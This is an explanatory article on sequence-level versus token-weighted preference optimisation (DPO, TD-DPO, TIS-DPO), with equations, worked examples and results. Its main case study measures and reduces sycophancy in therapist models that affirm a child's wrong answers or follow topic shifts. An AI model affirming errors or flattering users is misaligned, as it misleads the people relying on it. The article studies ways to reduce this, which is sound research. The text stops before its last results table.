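# Gradient dilution and background drift in sequence-level preference optimisation

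## Preference pairs and the whole-response loss

Preference optimisation is a stage of large language model training in which the model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used method, DPO, which compares the two responses as wholes. Often only a few words make one response better than the other. Critics argue that much of the DPO update then goes to the remaining words ("gradient dilution") and that training shifts behaviour nobody asked to change ("background drift"). Both criticisms are based on how the DPO loss adds up contributions from individual tokens. Other researchers think the problem is small or that simpler remedies fix it.

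### Tokens, log-probabilities and preference pairs

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on the prompt and on the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the response. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

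$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ the prompt, $y$ a response of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the response tokens before it. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.36 and log-probability −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11, or about −1.02. Each token adds one term to the sum, whether it is a comma or a "not" that changes the meaning of the response.

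Preference training normally follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers adjust the model's parameters to make a set of good responses more probable. SFT gives the model examples to imitate but none to avoid. A preference pair provides both, since it consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). Rafailov and colleagues note that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. People can label the pairs, but Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training that most current DPO work takes the labels from a strong language model.

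Turning such labels into a loss requires an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score, the reward $r$, and makes the probability of winning depend on the difference between the two scores:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change these probabilities. Each score applies to a whole response, and the model does not divide it among the words.

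### The DPO loss and its gradient

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model to the labels. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training, normally the SFT model. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the language model's probability distribution is from the reference model's.

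Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that this penalised problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)} \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The best model is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The normaliser $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it too expensive to compute. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same constant for both responses and drops out of the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can supply. Write $\Delta$ for the margin, that is, how much more the chosen response's log-probability has risen than the rejected one's, relative to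 the reference model:

$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The DPO loss for one pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta)$$

with $\theta$ for the parameters under training. Developers average it over all pairs and minimise it like any other classification loss, with no separate reward model and no sampling from the model during training. It is a sequence-level, or whole-response, loss: a response affects it only through its total log-probability. And because only the margin counts, the loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

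Since each log-probability is a sum over tokens, the gradient splits by token too:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta\Delta) \left( \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t}) \right)$$

The factor in front, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, has no index $t$, so it is the same for every token in the pair. Training steps go against the gradient, so they push up the log-probability of every token in the chosen response and push down that of every token in the rejected response, all scaled by this factor. Later remedies use token weights, each of which multiplies one token's log-probability in the loss. DPO is the case where every token weight is 1.

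The factor varies between pairs. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.05 at the start of training, when the margin is zero. It falls to about 0.012 at a margin of 20 and rises to about 0.088 at a margin of −20, where the model has the pair the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. The weighting lets DPO concentrate on the pairs that need work, but DPO has no explicit counterpart for tokens within a pair. Tokens with the same factor can still contribute different amounts to the update, because the gradient of a token's log-probability is typically small where the model already predicts the token with near certainty. A count of tokens therefore cannot measure their share of the update.

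The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the reference model. A large $\beta$ keeps it close, while a small one lets it deviate further and risks over-optimising. This is because the update for a pair has mostly faded when $\beta\Delta$ reaches about 3, which takes a margin of 6 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 30 at $\beta = 0.1$. The loss is the same whichever tokens the extra log-probability comes from. Lambert contrasts DPO with online reinforcement learning, which draws fresh samples from the model and applies the KL penalty to each of them. In DPO, the dataset and the chosen $\beta$ fix the optimum in advance.

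Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), a variant often used as a baseline, scores a response by $\beta$ times its average log-probability per token and uses no reference model. Its loss also includes a fixed target $\gamma$ for how far the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. All tokens within a response still have equal weight.

### Where DPO is still in use

DPO first mattered because it needed few resources. Lambert recounts that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open when DPO appeared in May 2023, and that by autumn models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 had shown that it worked. It now has a more modest role. Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two 2025 models whose developers applied DPO to reasoning traces after SFT. NVIDIA combined it with a second loss for Nemotron 3, and Liquid AI used a length-normalised version for LFM2 before a final round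 of reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers. Lambert's hypothesis is that DPO is "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model", because most laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models.

He also thinks that which DPO variant is used matters far less than the base model and the data. If he is right, even correctly diagnosing what is wrong with the loss may lead to only a small improvement, and a comparison that changes both the data and the loss will be hard to interpret.

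### A pair in which one phrase decides

Suppose a model is helping a therapist teach a child colours, and the child has just said that apples are blue. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) use this setting in *TD-DPO*, where they want such a model to stop agreeing with mistakes. A constructed pair for this prompt might look like this.

| | Common prefix | Difference | Shared text after the difference |
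|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | You said blue. | Not quite. | Look at the apple in the picture. |
| Rejected | You said blue. | That's right. | Look at the apple in the picture. |

The preference depends on two of the twelve words in each response. These are difference tokens, meaning they are in a part of one response that has no match in the other. All other tokens are shared tokens. The common prefix is the run of identical tokens from the start of both responses to the point where they first differ.

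The upward and downward pushes on token probabilities are guaranteed to cancel exactly only in the common prefix, where each token follows identical text in both responses. The last sentence is also identical, but it follows "Not quite" in one response and "That's right" in the other. The model computes its probabilities from different contexts, so the two sets of gradients need not cancel. Training may therefore change the probability of "Look at the apple in the picture", even though the preference was not about that sentence.

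Gradient dilution is the claim that much of a whole-response loss's update goes to tokens like these, which do not decide the preference. The claim is about quantity, so evidence can settle it. Background drift occurs when preference training changes the model's probabilities for text unrelated to the preference. In the example, this would include changes in the probabilities of the instruction to look at the picture and of the model's answers about arithmetic or the weather. Lai and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for drift on the tokens shared by both responses in a pair. A loss could reduce drift in their sense without affecting the wider kind, since a change to the model's parameters can affect prompts that appear in no pair.

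The example also favours the critics more than most data would, because it is a minimal-edit pair, in which the two responses differ only in the words that matter. In the standard DPO procedure, the two responses are independent samples from the same model and may differ in nearly every sentence, so a difference token need not be decisive. If the rejected response had used "photo" where the chosen one used "picture", that word would also be a difference token, but it would have no bearing on which answer is better.

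### The complaint and its two names

The objection to equal token weights predates the terms "gradient dilution" and "background drift". In August 2024, *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* contrasted DPO's exclusively sequence-level view with a loss that adds weights for critical tokens. That October, Liu, Bai and colleagues traced the problem in *TIS-DPO* to DPO's derivation, which treats the whole response as a single action in a bandit problem. They rewrote the loss as a sum over tokens to show that it raises every token of the chosen response uniformly, including tokens that deserve a low reward. The same month, *2D-DPO* proposed scoring segments of a response, so that poor passages in the chosen response and good ones in the rejected response receive less optimisation. Liu and colleagues also credit other work from that year that tried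 to identify the important tokens or reasoning steps during data collection, using tree search or GPT-4 annotations.

In *TAB-PO* (March 2026), Fodeh, Ma and colleagues train models to extract structured records from text, where the chosen and rejected outputs share nearly all their brackets and field names. They call the resulting spread of the update over formatting tokens gradient dilution. By their count, the tokens that carry a scored decision make up about 20.0% of the output in a dataset of messages between patients and clinicians, and 13.4% in a dataset of scientific text. *TD-DPO* (Lai and colleagues, July 2026) uses both "gradient dilution" and "background drift", but mentions gradient dilution only in passing, without defining it or citing a source. Either term may well be older than these papers.

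The emphasis has also shifted from error to waste. Liu and colleagues worried mostly that a whole-response loss rewards bad tokens that happen to sit in a good response. Fodeh and colleagues worry more that it spreads the update over tokens that are neither good nor bad. Correcting the error requires some estimate of each token's merit, but a much cruder method, such as a list of common words or a comparison of the two texts, might be enough to reduce the waste.

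Recent work raises both complaints. Saini and Tang (2026) address the complaint about waste in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*. In HH-RLHF, a public set of dialogue preferences from Anthropic, they find that only 69 distinct tokens account for 55.1% of all response text and 85.9% of the text that the two responses in a pair share. They remove frequent tokens from the loss, whichever response the tokens appear in. *GAW-PO* (October 2026) is closer to the complaint about error. It keeps the full penalty for some tokens of the rejected response and lowers it for those whose suppression it estimates would damage preferred behaviour.

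## The case for weighting the tokens where the responses differ

If two responses share most of their text, comparing them shows which tokens differ. Advocates of difference weighting think a preference loss needs little more than that comparison to target a fault. If the fault is in a short span, that span will be among the tokens that differ, so they argue that the loss should act mainly on those tokens.

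The idea goes back at least to *RLHF-V* (2023), which dealt with models that give false descriptions of images. People corrected the wrong segments of the model's answers, and the loss gave corrected segments more weight than unchanged ones, on the grounds that a correction reveals human judgement more directly.

Some of the best evidence for the premise comes from programming. In *Focused-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 programs for one problem from a 7-billion-parameter code model. The programs mostly began and ended alike and differed in a few short spans in between. Up to 90.02% of the finished programs were right when the model continued from a correct version of such a span, compared with 3.17% when it continued from an incorrect one. Other parts of the programs showed no such gap. This is stronger evidence than a count of shared words, because it shows that the short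 span changes the outcome. But it comes from a single illustrative problem, and a conversation doesn't pass or fail tests as a program does.

### The task: not affirming a child's wrong answer

TD-DPO (Token-level Difference Direct Preference Optimization) applies the idea to conversation. Lai and colleagues train models to act as the therapist in dialogues with autistic children. The dialogues follow Applied Behavior Analysis (ABA), a therapy that breaks skills into small steps and drills each one. The therapist gives an instruction and promptly rewards a correct response. After an incorrect response, the therapist withholds praise, because it could teach the child the wrong answer, then repeats or simplifies the instruction and offers a hint.

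Language models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. Lai and colleagues look for two forms of it. In error affirmation, for example, a child says that apples are blue and the model agrees. In instruction shift, the child answers a question about colours by asking for candy, and the model starts chatting about candy. Under their strict standard, a response that says "never mind" without correcting the child also fails. GPT-4o avoided sycophancy on only 25.8% of the test items and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 56.0%. The specialised model from *ASD-iLLM* (2025), fine-tuned on clinical dialogues, reached 58.2%.

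Lai and colleagues improved that model somewhat by fine-tuning it further on the chosen responses alone, which raised its rate to 68.1%. DPO on the same pairs raised it to 86.8%, so negative examples clearly help here. They object to DPO's side effects. In one test dialogue, the child says that excavators have wings. The fine-tuned model agreed. The DPO model corrected the child, but then repeatedly asked "What type of machine is it?" The TD-DPO model corrected the child without the repetition.

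To test whether the fault is confined to a short span, Lai and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the smallest sycophantic part of each of 503 sycophantic responses. The marked text covered 43% of the characters on average, with a median of 40%. The rejected responses in training averaged 13 characters, and 43% of a response that length is five or six characters. That is short, but it is a large share of the response, well above the 13% to 20% that Fodeh and colleagues counted in their extraction tasks, so the dilution argument is weaker here than the word "localized" suggests.

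### Building pairs that differ in few words

Difference weighting works best with pairs that developers build to differ only slightly, because a comparison of two independent samples would mark nearly every word as different. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), a stronger language model lightly revises a response, and the revision becomes the chosen response. Lai and colleagues adapt this procedure under the name Minimal Edit Data Augmentation (MEDA).

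MEDA starts from a real therapy dialogue. GPT-4.1 writes two replacements for the child's last utterance, a confident factual error and an evasion, each likely to lead the therapist model, ASD-iLLM, into a mistake. ASD-iLLM then answers, and GPT-4.1 judges whether the answer is sycophantic. A sycophantic answer becomes the rejected response, and GPT-4.1 repairs it with as few changes as possible to produce the chosen one. A sound answer becomes the chosen response, and GPT-4.1 adds a fault to it to produce the rejected one. One response in every pair is therefore the therapist model's own output, which Lai and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

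They drew 500 dialogue histories from the training part of the ASD-iLLM data and 100 from its test part, which gave 1,000 training pairs and 200 test pairs. An expert with four years of experience in autism intervention removed pairs that broke the ABA rules and revised the test items where necessary. This left 912 training pairs and 182 test items. Half of the test items had factual errors and half had evasions.

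The edits were larger than the name implies. Measured by edit distance, the two responses in a training pair were on average 37.1% similar, so more of the text differed than matched. Pairs about factual errors reached 47.0%, but pairs about evasions only 26.4%, because bringing a conversation back to its topic takes more rewriting. The responses were also very short, at about 16 Chinese characters for the chosen and 13 for the rejected. The responses in the apple example, which share ten of twelve words, overlap much more than those in the data behind TD-DPO's results. Getting small edits from a language model is probably difficult in general. The revised pairs in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* had an average Jaccard similarity (a measure of overlap) of only 43.11 out of 100, and they were by far the most alike of the datasets compared there.

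Other properties of a pair matter besides how similar its two responses are. Lai and colleagues repeated the last step of MEDA with other editors and trained the same model with TD-DPO on each resulting set.

| Editor | Average similarity of the pairs | Non-sycophancy rate after TD-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.1% | 92.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.3% | 85.7% |

The closest pairs gave the worst result, but three editors are too few to show a trend, and they surely differ in how well they understand the therapy. Still, the choice of editor may matter as much as the choice of loss. The gap between the best and worst editors is 6.6 points, while TD-DPO's lead over DPO on the same model and pairs is 5.5 points.

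### Finding the differences and weighting them

TD-DPO locates the edits by finding the longest run of text that occurs in both responses and marking it as shared. It repeats this on the text to either side of that run until nothing matches, and treats whatever remains as an edit. In the apple example, the longest common run is "Look at the apple in the picture." To the left of it, the longest common run is "You said blue." That leaves "Not quite" in the chosen response and "That's right" in the rejected one, which have no words in common and are therefore the edits.

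For Chinese, Lai and colleagues search by character and then map the result onto tokens, because token boundaries often fall in the wrong places. Searching by token instead gave almost the same result (91.8% against 92.3%).

The weights apply only to the rejected response. Write $\rho_t$ for the change in one token's log-probability relative to the reference model. The loss for a pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD-DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta^*), \qquad \Delta^* = \sum_t \rho_{w,t} - \sum_t w_t\, \rho_{l,t}$$

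where the token weight $w_t$ is 2 for a difference token and 0.5 for a shared token. Lai and colleagues leave the chosen response alone because most of its text is already good and strong updates to it might disturb what the model learned in fine-tuning. Variants that also or only weighted the chosen response did worse. They picked 2 and 0.5 from a search scored by the non-sycophancy rate, the same measure on which they then compare methods, which may flatter TD-DPO a little.

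The table below shows the loss on the apple pair partway through training, with invented numbers. The middle columns give the change in log-probability of each part of the text.

| Part of the text | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Adds to DPO margin | Adds to TD-DPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You said blue. | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Not quite. / That's right. | +1.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
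| Look at the apple in the picture. | 0 | −1.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Total | +1.2 | −3.2 | 4.4 | 5.8 |

Under DPO, almost a third of the margin comes from making "Look at the apple in the picture" less likely after "That's right", although nobody objected to that sentence. Under TD-DPO, 12% of the margin comes from that sentence and 86% from the decisive phrase, "That's right". The gradient follows the same pattern. With $\beta = 0.08$, the value used in the experiments, DPO multiplies every token's gradient by about 0.033. TD-DPO multiplies it by about 0.062 for "That's right", 0.015 for the shared words of the rejected response and 0.031 for all words of the chosen one.

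The unequal weights have a side effect in the common prefix. DPO's upward and downward pushes on "You said blue." cancel, but TD-DPO gives the upward push a weight of 1 and the downward push only 0.5, so half of the upward push remains. The closing sentence likewise gets a full push up in the chosen response and half a push down in the rejected one. TD-DPO therefore adds some imitation of the chosen response to the preference loss, even on text where DPO would have had no effect. If shared text degrades less under TD-DPO, this extra imitation may be part of the reason.

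The method also depends on the rejected response containing the fault. Suppose the rejected response were "Look at the apple in the picture", and the chosen one put "Not quite" in front of it. The fault is then an omission. Every word of the rejected response also occurs in the chosen one, so they all get weight 0.5 and nothing gets weight 2. This case is realistic, because failing to correct the child is one of the kinds of sycophancy that Lai and colleagues asked GPT-4o to mark.

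Zhang and colleagues find where the chosen and rejected programs differ by stripping off their common beginning and ending, and give the remaining middle a weight of 2 in both. They keep the common ending in the chosen program's score but drop it from the rejected program's. Training therefore only pushes the ending's probability up, which is a stronger form of TD-DPO's asymmetry. They report a 42.86% relative improvement on the hardest problems of one coding benchmark, though a relative figure can look large when few problems were solved to begin with.

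If only the differences are weighted, a model could lower the loss by producing the key concepts without proper context or a complete answer. *Self-alignment of Large Video Language Models with Refined Regularized Preference Optimization* (2025), which concerns models that answer questions about video, warns of this risk because it bases its preference term on the differing passages alone. To counter it, the method adds a token-level penalty for departing from the reference model. TD-DPO has no such penalty and relies on the remaining weight of 0.5 to preserve the shared text. A version with zero weight on shared tokens in both responses scored lower, at 87.9%.

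TD-DPO would double the penalty on a harmless token that happens to differ between the responses. *GAW-PO* never raises a weight above 1 and can spare such a token, but it must estimate which tokens are harmless, a step that a text comparison avoids.

### Results on the sycophancy test

Lai and colleagues trained three base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, first on the clinical dialogues and then on the 912 pairs. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V4 and a human expert with three years of experience judged the answers. The non-sycophancy rate is the percentage of the 182 test items on which a judge found no sycophancy. Two of the rival methods also select or weight tokens. ConfPO trains on tokens to which the model gives low probability, and OTPO weights tokens by how well they match in meaning across the two responses.

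Each cell gives the rates according to GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V4 and the expert, in that order.

| Method | Llama3-Chinese-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 61.0 / 68.1 / 60.4 | 63.7 / 65.9 / 64.8 | 58.2 / 58.9 / 57.1 |
| DPO | 78.6 / 85.7 / 79.7 | 79.7 / 87.9 / 81.3 | 86.8 / 89.0 / 87.9 |
| SimPO | 83.0 / 89.0 / 85.2 | 80.2 / 84.6 / 84.6 | 77.5 / 79.7 / 79.1 |
| ConfPO | 73.1 / 70.3 / 72.0 | 68.1 / 67.6 / 70.3 | 70.3 / 70.3 / 69.8 |
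| OTPO | 78.6 / 87.9 / 78.6 | 79.7 / 87.4 / 82.4 | 90.1 / 91.2 / 91.2 |
| TD-DPO | 88.5 / 91.8 / 89.0 | 89.0 / 93.4 / 90.7 | 92.3 / 90.7 / 92.9 |

TD-DPO has the highest rate in eight of the nine comparisons. Its average across all nine is 90.9%, against 85.2% for OTPO and 84.1% for DPO. By the expert's count, TD-DPO beat DPO by 17 items on Llama, 17 on Yi and 9 on Qwen. The expert's verdict is the strongest evidence, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the edits in the training pairs and judged the results.

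TD-DPO's lead is more secure on some models than on others. A rate near 90% on 182 items has a margin of error of about four points, so the nine-point gaps on Llama and Yi are hard to attribute to chance. On Qwen, TD-DPO and OTPO are within four items of each other under every judge, and OTPO leads by one item under DeepSeek-V4. On Llama, the method closest to TD-DPO was CPO, which is not in the table. CPO combines a preference loss on whole responses with an ordinary likelihood term for the chosen response. It scored 86.8% under GPT-4.1, three items behind TD-DPO, and fell further behind on the other two models.

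For fairness, Lai and colleagues gave all methods the same settings, including $\beta = 0.08$, but a $\beta$ that suits DPO's totals may be far too small for SimPO's per-token averages. The comparison with DPO, whose loss has the same form as their method's, is therefore probably more informative than the one with SimPO.

GPT-4.1 judged 24 of Qwen's answers sycophantic after DPO and 14 after TD-DPO. Uncaught factual errors fell from 14 to 9, and evasions from 10 to 5. TD-DPO helped at least as much with evasions, where the pairs differ most and the fault is least localized. If its advantage came only from sparing shared text, it should have helped more with factual errors, but the counts are too small to be conclusive.

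All 182 items contain a wrong or evasive reply from the child, so a model that never affirmed anything would score 100%, although ABA requires the therapist to reward correct answers promptly. A broader evaluation partly addresses this problem. GPT-4o played an autistic child in 50 dialogues of 20 turns each, and three clinicians scored the therapist models on eight criteria from 0 to 4. TD-DPO had the best overall score of the models, with 3.27 for adherence to ABA. The clinicians agreed well on the ranking of the models but only moderately on the scores. A clinician rated the simulated child's authenticity at 2.96 out of 4. Lai and colleagues state that none of this is clinical validation and that their results may not carry over to other languages and cultures.

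### Why DPO's answers ran on

Lai and colleagues used two diagnostics to examine the repetition. In one, they gave each Qwen-based model the dialogue and the complete reference answer, then measured the probability it assigned to the special token that marks the end of an answer. A model that stops correctly should assign this token a high probability there. DPO and OTPO assigned it lower probabilities than the fine-tuned model did, while TD-DPO stayed close to the fine-tuned model.

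A low end-token probability at one position may not matter if the model stops a word later. So they let each model continue for 16 more tokens, always taking the most probable one, and counted the cases in which the end token's probability never rose above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, TD-DPO and the fine-tuned model had almost the same number of these cases, and DPO had more. At 0.5, TD-DPO had slightly more than the fine-tuned model but still far fewer than DPO. This is consistent with the answer lengths on the test items, which averaged 17.8 tokens for DPO and 7.8 for TD-DPO.

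The other diagnostic measures drift on the shared text directly. For each token of the reference answer, Lai and colleagues computed the negative log-likelihood (the log-probability with its sign reversed) and subtracted the fine-tuned model's value. DPO and TD-DPO had moved by nearly the same amounts on the difference tokens, but DPO had moved further on the shared tokens. For the advocates, the central result is that TD-DPO makes the change the preference pairs are meant to teach while disturbing the rest less.

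The result supports them up to a point. The measurement uses the reference answer, and TD-DPO leaves the chosen responses in training unweighted, so similar movement on the difference tokens there is not surprising. The doubled weight acts on the faulty words of the rejected response, and a test on the reference answer cannot show how far their probability fell. The result also concerns drift only in the narrow sense, on text within the pair.

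The diagnostics also don't isolate the cause. TD-DPO pushes down less on shared text and leaves a net upward push there. Either effect would keep the reference answer's shared words probable and, if the training code treats the end token as shared text, would also protect the model's ability to stop. Whichever effect is responsible, the finding that DPO weakens the end token still holds, and it gives a concrete explanation of how training on a preference about affirming errors can leave a model unable to end its answer.

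### A test on multiple-choice questions

Lai and colleagues also tested the loss outside autism therapy, on the Sycophancy Answer Assessment (SAA) dataset. Chen, Huang and Chen (2025), in *Self-Augmented Preference Alignment for Sycophancy Reduction in LLMs*, built it from multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests an answer. Half of the suggestions in the training selection were correct. The model has to accept those and reject the others, so a model that always disagreed would not do well, although it would on the therapy test.

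Lai and colleagues kept 2,539 suitable examples, trained Qwen2.5-7B with each method on nine tenths of them and tested on the rest. This evaluates the loss on new data, but does not show whether a model trained on therapy dialogues becomes less sycophantic elsewhere.

TD-DPO had the highest accuracy, at 73.5%. SPPO, a whole-response method that treats alignment as a two-player game, came next at 71.5%, followed by ConfPO at 71.2%, DPO at 70.8%, OTPO at 69.2% and SimPO at 68.9%. The test set has roughly 250 questions, so TD-DPO answered about five more correctly than SPPO and about seven more than DPO, and differences this small could be due to chance.

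Lai and colleagues attribute the modest gain to the format, since choosing an option leaves little fine-grained overlap for the weights to act on. The form of the DPO gradient is consistent with this explanation. In one pair from Chen and colleagues, the chosen response is "The best answer is: (A) 12/22/2006" and the rejected one is "The best answer is: (B) 01/31/2007". Everything before the option letter is common prefix, where the DPO gradient terms cancel anyway, and almost no shared text follows. Token weights therefore have little unwanted gradient to reduce. A more demanding test would use long responses with a lot of shared text after the decisive phrase, because DPO can change the probabilities of those shared words even though nobody objected to them.

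## The case for estimating token importance with a second model

A text comparison shows where two responses differ, but not which differences matter. Two independent answers to the same question differ in many word choices that don't affect quality. Some researchers therefore use a second model to estimate each token's importance, usually one that has learned from the preference data which tokens are typical of good and bad responses.

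In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) measured token importance directly in wrong solutions to mathematics problems. After each token of a solution, they had Llama-3-8B complete the rest 64 times and checked the answers. They defined the critical token as the first one from which no completion was correct and after which the success rate stayed below 5%. All 100 wrong solutions from the MATH problem set had such a token, as did 99 of 100 from GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. In one solution the critical token was "owed", and replacing it with "paid" made a correct answer much more likely. When they barred the critical token and let the model pick another, about 30% of single attempts succeeded.

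In 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions, the critical token differed from the error that human annotators had marked. About a fifth of the critical tokens were function words, which a method that ignores common words might discard. A text comparison might well have flagged the critical tokens, but it would also have flagged every other word that differed between two solutions.

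Completing a solution 64 times from every token takes too much computation for a whole training set. Lin and colleagues instead fine-tune one copy of the model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones. A token is suspect if the first copy gives it a low probability and the second gives it a high one. On GSM8K, this method takes as little as 0.002% of the computation needed for the repeated completions. Their loss, cDPO, uses the difference between the two copies to weight tokens in the incorrect solutions, and they report that it outperformed earlier DPO variants on both problem sets.

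### The ideal dataset behind TIS-DPO

Liu and colleagues apply a similar contrast between two models to conversation. They derive their weights from the condition under which DPO's equal token weights would be right, which is that the next token has the same expected reward $R^*$ at every position in a response.

Real data do not meet this condition. To argue that this matters, Liu and colleagues treat a response's reward as the average of its token rewards and prove an upper limit on the probability that the chosen response has the lower average. The limit is higher when token rewards vary over a wider range, so uneven rewards allow for more mislabelled pairs. But an upper limit does not show that such pairs are common.

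To get from the real data to the ideal data, they use importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating an average over one distribution from samples of another. It multiplies each sample by its probability under the desired distribution, divided by its probability under the actual one. Among all token distributions with expected reward $R^*$, Liu and colleagues look for the one closest to the real data in KL divergence. The solution is

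$$D^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{D(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{w_t}, \qquad w_t = k\, e^{\mu r_t}$$

where $D$ is the real distribution, $D^*$ the ideal one, $r_t$ the token's reward, and $k$ and $\mu$ are constants for a given context. With a positive $\mu$, high-reward tokens are rarer in the ideal data than in the real data, and low-reward tokens are more common. Each real token therefore counts $1/w_t$ times in the reward that training maximises. Solving for the best model, as in the derivation of DPO, moves $w_t$ to the other side of the equation, where it multiplies the token's log-probability in the loss. A high-reward token in the chosen response thus ends up with a large weight. For the rejected response Liu and colleagues make $\mu$ negative, so that the large weights fall on low-reward tokens.

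### Computing a token's weight

Nobody knows the true token rewards. Liu and colleagues estimate them by comparing a model $\pi^+$ that leans towards good responses with a model $\pi^-$ that leans towards bad ones, an idea they take from work on the token rewards implicit in DPO:

$$w_t = k\, e^{\mu s_t}, \qquad s_t = \min\big(U,\ \max(L,\ \log (p^+_t / p^-_t))\big)$$

Here $p^+_t$ and $p^-_t$ are the probabilities that $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ give the token. The formula replaces any log-ratio below $L$ with $L$ and any above $U$ with $U$. In importance sampling, a few extreme ratios commonly dominate the update, and this clamping prevents that. In the experiments, $k$ is 1, $L$ is −0.5, $U$ is 1.5, and $\mu$ is 1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones.

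In the apple example, suppose that after "You said blue." the good model gives "Not" a probability of 0.30 and the bad model gives it 0.10. The ratio is 3 and its logarithm is 1.10, which is within the limits. Because "Not" is in the chosen response, its weight is $e^{1.10}$, or 3. The table adds a few more tokens, also with invented probabilities. In this version, the rejected response ends in "photo" where the chosen one has "picture".

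| Token | Response | $\pi^+$ | $\pi^-$ | Log-ratio | After clamping | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not | chosen | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 3.00 |
| picture | chosen | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| That's | rejected | 0.10 | 0.40 | −1.39 | −0.50 | 1.65 |
| Look | rejected | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| photo | rejected | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

TIS-DPO gives "Photo" a weight of 1 instead of TD-DPO's 2, and removes most of the penalty on "Look", a sensible word in an otherwise bad response. But neutral tokens keep the same weight as in DPO, so TIS-DPO mainly corrects updates that push tokens in the wrong direction. It reduces waste only to the extent that decisive tokens gain weight relative to neutral ones.

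TIS-DPO also sets different limits on the weights, from 0.61 to 4.48 in a chosen response and from 0.22 to 1.65 in a rejected one. It can therefore give much more weight to the merits of a chosen response than to the faults of a rejected one, whereas TD-DPO does not reweight the chosen response.

With $\rho_t$ again for the change in a token's log-probability relative to the reference model, the loss for a pair is

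$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TIS-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_t w_{w,t}\, \rho_{w,t} - \beta \sum_t w_{l,t}\, \rho_{l,t} - \eta\right)$$

The term $\eta$, which comes from an earlier method called TDPO, compares how far the model's whole next-token distribution has moved from the reference model's along each response. Removing it made little difference to the results. The weights stay fixed during training because Liu and colleagues compute them beforehand.

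The two models were obtained in three ways. The first, which takes the least compute, gives the original model contrasting instructions, to be a harmless assistant or a harmful one. The second fine-tunes one copy on the chosen responses and another on the rejected responses. The third trains one copy with DPO on the preference pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped.

### Results of TIS-DPO

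Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety preferences, and on HH-RLHF. They tested the models on harmful requests and had Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers it judged safe. PPO is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and KTO learns from responses labelled individually as good or bad.

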